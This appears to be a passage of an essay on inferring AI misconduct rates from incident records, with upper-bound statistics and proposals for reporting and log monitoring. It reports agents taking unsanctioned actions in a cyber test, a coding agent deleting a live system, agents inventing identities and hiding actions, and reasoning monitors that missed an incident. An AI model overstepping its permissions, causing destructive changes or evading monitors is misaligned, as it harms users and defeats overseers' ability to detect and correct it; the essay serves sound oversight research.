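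Unlike public traces, the test provides a denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. The 95% interval would be about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent because later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left on GitHub. The rate also applies only to hard tasks with open internet access and no filters, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

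### What silence proves

Suppose that nobody has recorded a certain kind of misconduct in $n$ independent uses of a model. If its true probability per use is $p$, the chance of seeing no events is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. This chance falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is

$$p < \frac{3}{n}.$$

That assumes that every event gets recorded. If only a fraction $d$ of events would be, the probability of a recorded event per use is $p \times d$, and the bound becomes

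$$p < \frac{3}{n \times d}.$$

For a million uses without a recorded event:

| Share of events that would be recorded | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events that could have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 10% | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |

An absence of recorded failures is some evidence of safety, but its strength depends on $d$, which nobody knows for misconduct by AI systems. The worst cases may also have the lowest $d$. If a model hides what it does, a record of events that people noticed will include only its clumsy attempts. When $d$ is close to zero, even a large number of uses without a recorded failure is little evidence of safety.

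Although a catastrophe would be hard to overlook, $d$ may not be high for the most severe failures, because people can notice a harm without learning its cause. Bollinger and colleagues describe a 13-hour outage in December 2025, after a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business responded to a routine repair task by deleting and rebuilding a live system. Customers could tell that the service was down, but not that an agent was responsible.

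The choice of $n$ matters as much. A model can attack strangers online only if it has internet access, and it may do so only when its task is very hard. If 1% of the million uses meet both conditions, the relevant $n$ is 10,000, and with $d = 1\%$ the upper bound for those uses is 3%. Similar uses also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones, because a thousand runs of an easy task are little evidence about a difficult one. A bound for one model doesn't apply to its successor.

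### How to record more of what happens

For an event to reach the public record, somebody must notice it, trace it to an AI system and report it. A legal duty to report raises only the probability of the last step. Suppose that companies trace 5% of incidents to their models and publish a fifth of those, so that $d$ is 1%. Compulsory publication would raise $d$ to 5% and lower the bound for a million uses from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 100,000. Without a new duty, better monitoring that let companies trace half of all incidents would raise $d$ to 10%. Both changes together would raise $d$ to 50% and lower the bound to 6 in a million.

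The European Union's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents within two to 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who consider this too slow for an emergency. A two-week delay hardly matters for estimating failure rates. It matters more whether outsiders can read the reports and whether failed attempts must be reported too. An attack that a maintainer blocked may not count as serious under a rule based on harm, though it is as informative about the model as a successful one.

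Labels on the accounts and code that an agent controls would make ordinary errors easier to trace, as signed commits do now. But an agent that invents identities is unlikely to label them correctly, so to trace those incidents a company would have to match the public activity against its own logs.

Access to logs would probably raise $d$ the most. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered a fourth that the search had missed. The fourth dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is far better evidence than a lack of press reports, because the number of transcripts is known. But four in 481 million is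 not a misconduct rate, since most of the transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an attack.

Searches of logs can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed its own Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A company that searches its logs should therefore test the search on planted incidents, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson did with planted citation errors, and publish the share it finds, which would be a direct estimate of one part of $d$.

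A company may also have reasons to report less than it finds. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and allowed Anthropic employees to share confidential information with the investigators, initially for eight weeks. Such an arrangement covers only known incidents at one company. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes routine, privacy-protecting monitoring of ordinary use inside AI companies and among their customers. Bollinger and colleagues want cloud providers to share data with independent monitors. That data would also cover systems whose developers keep no logs or refuse to share them.
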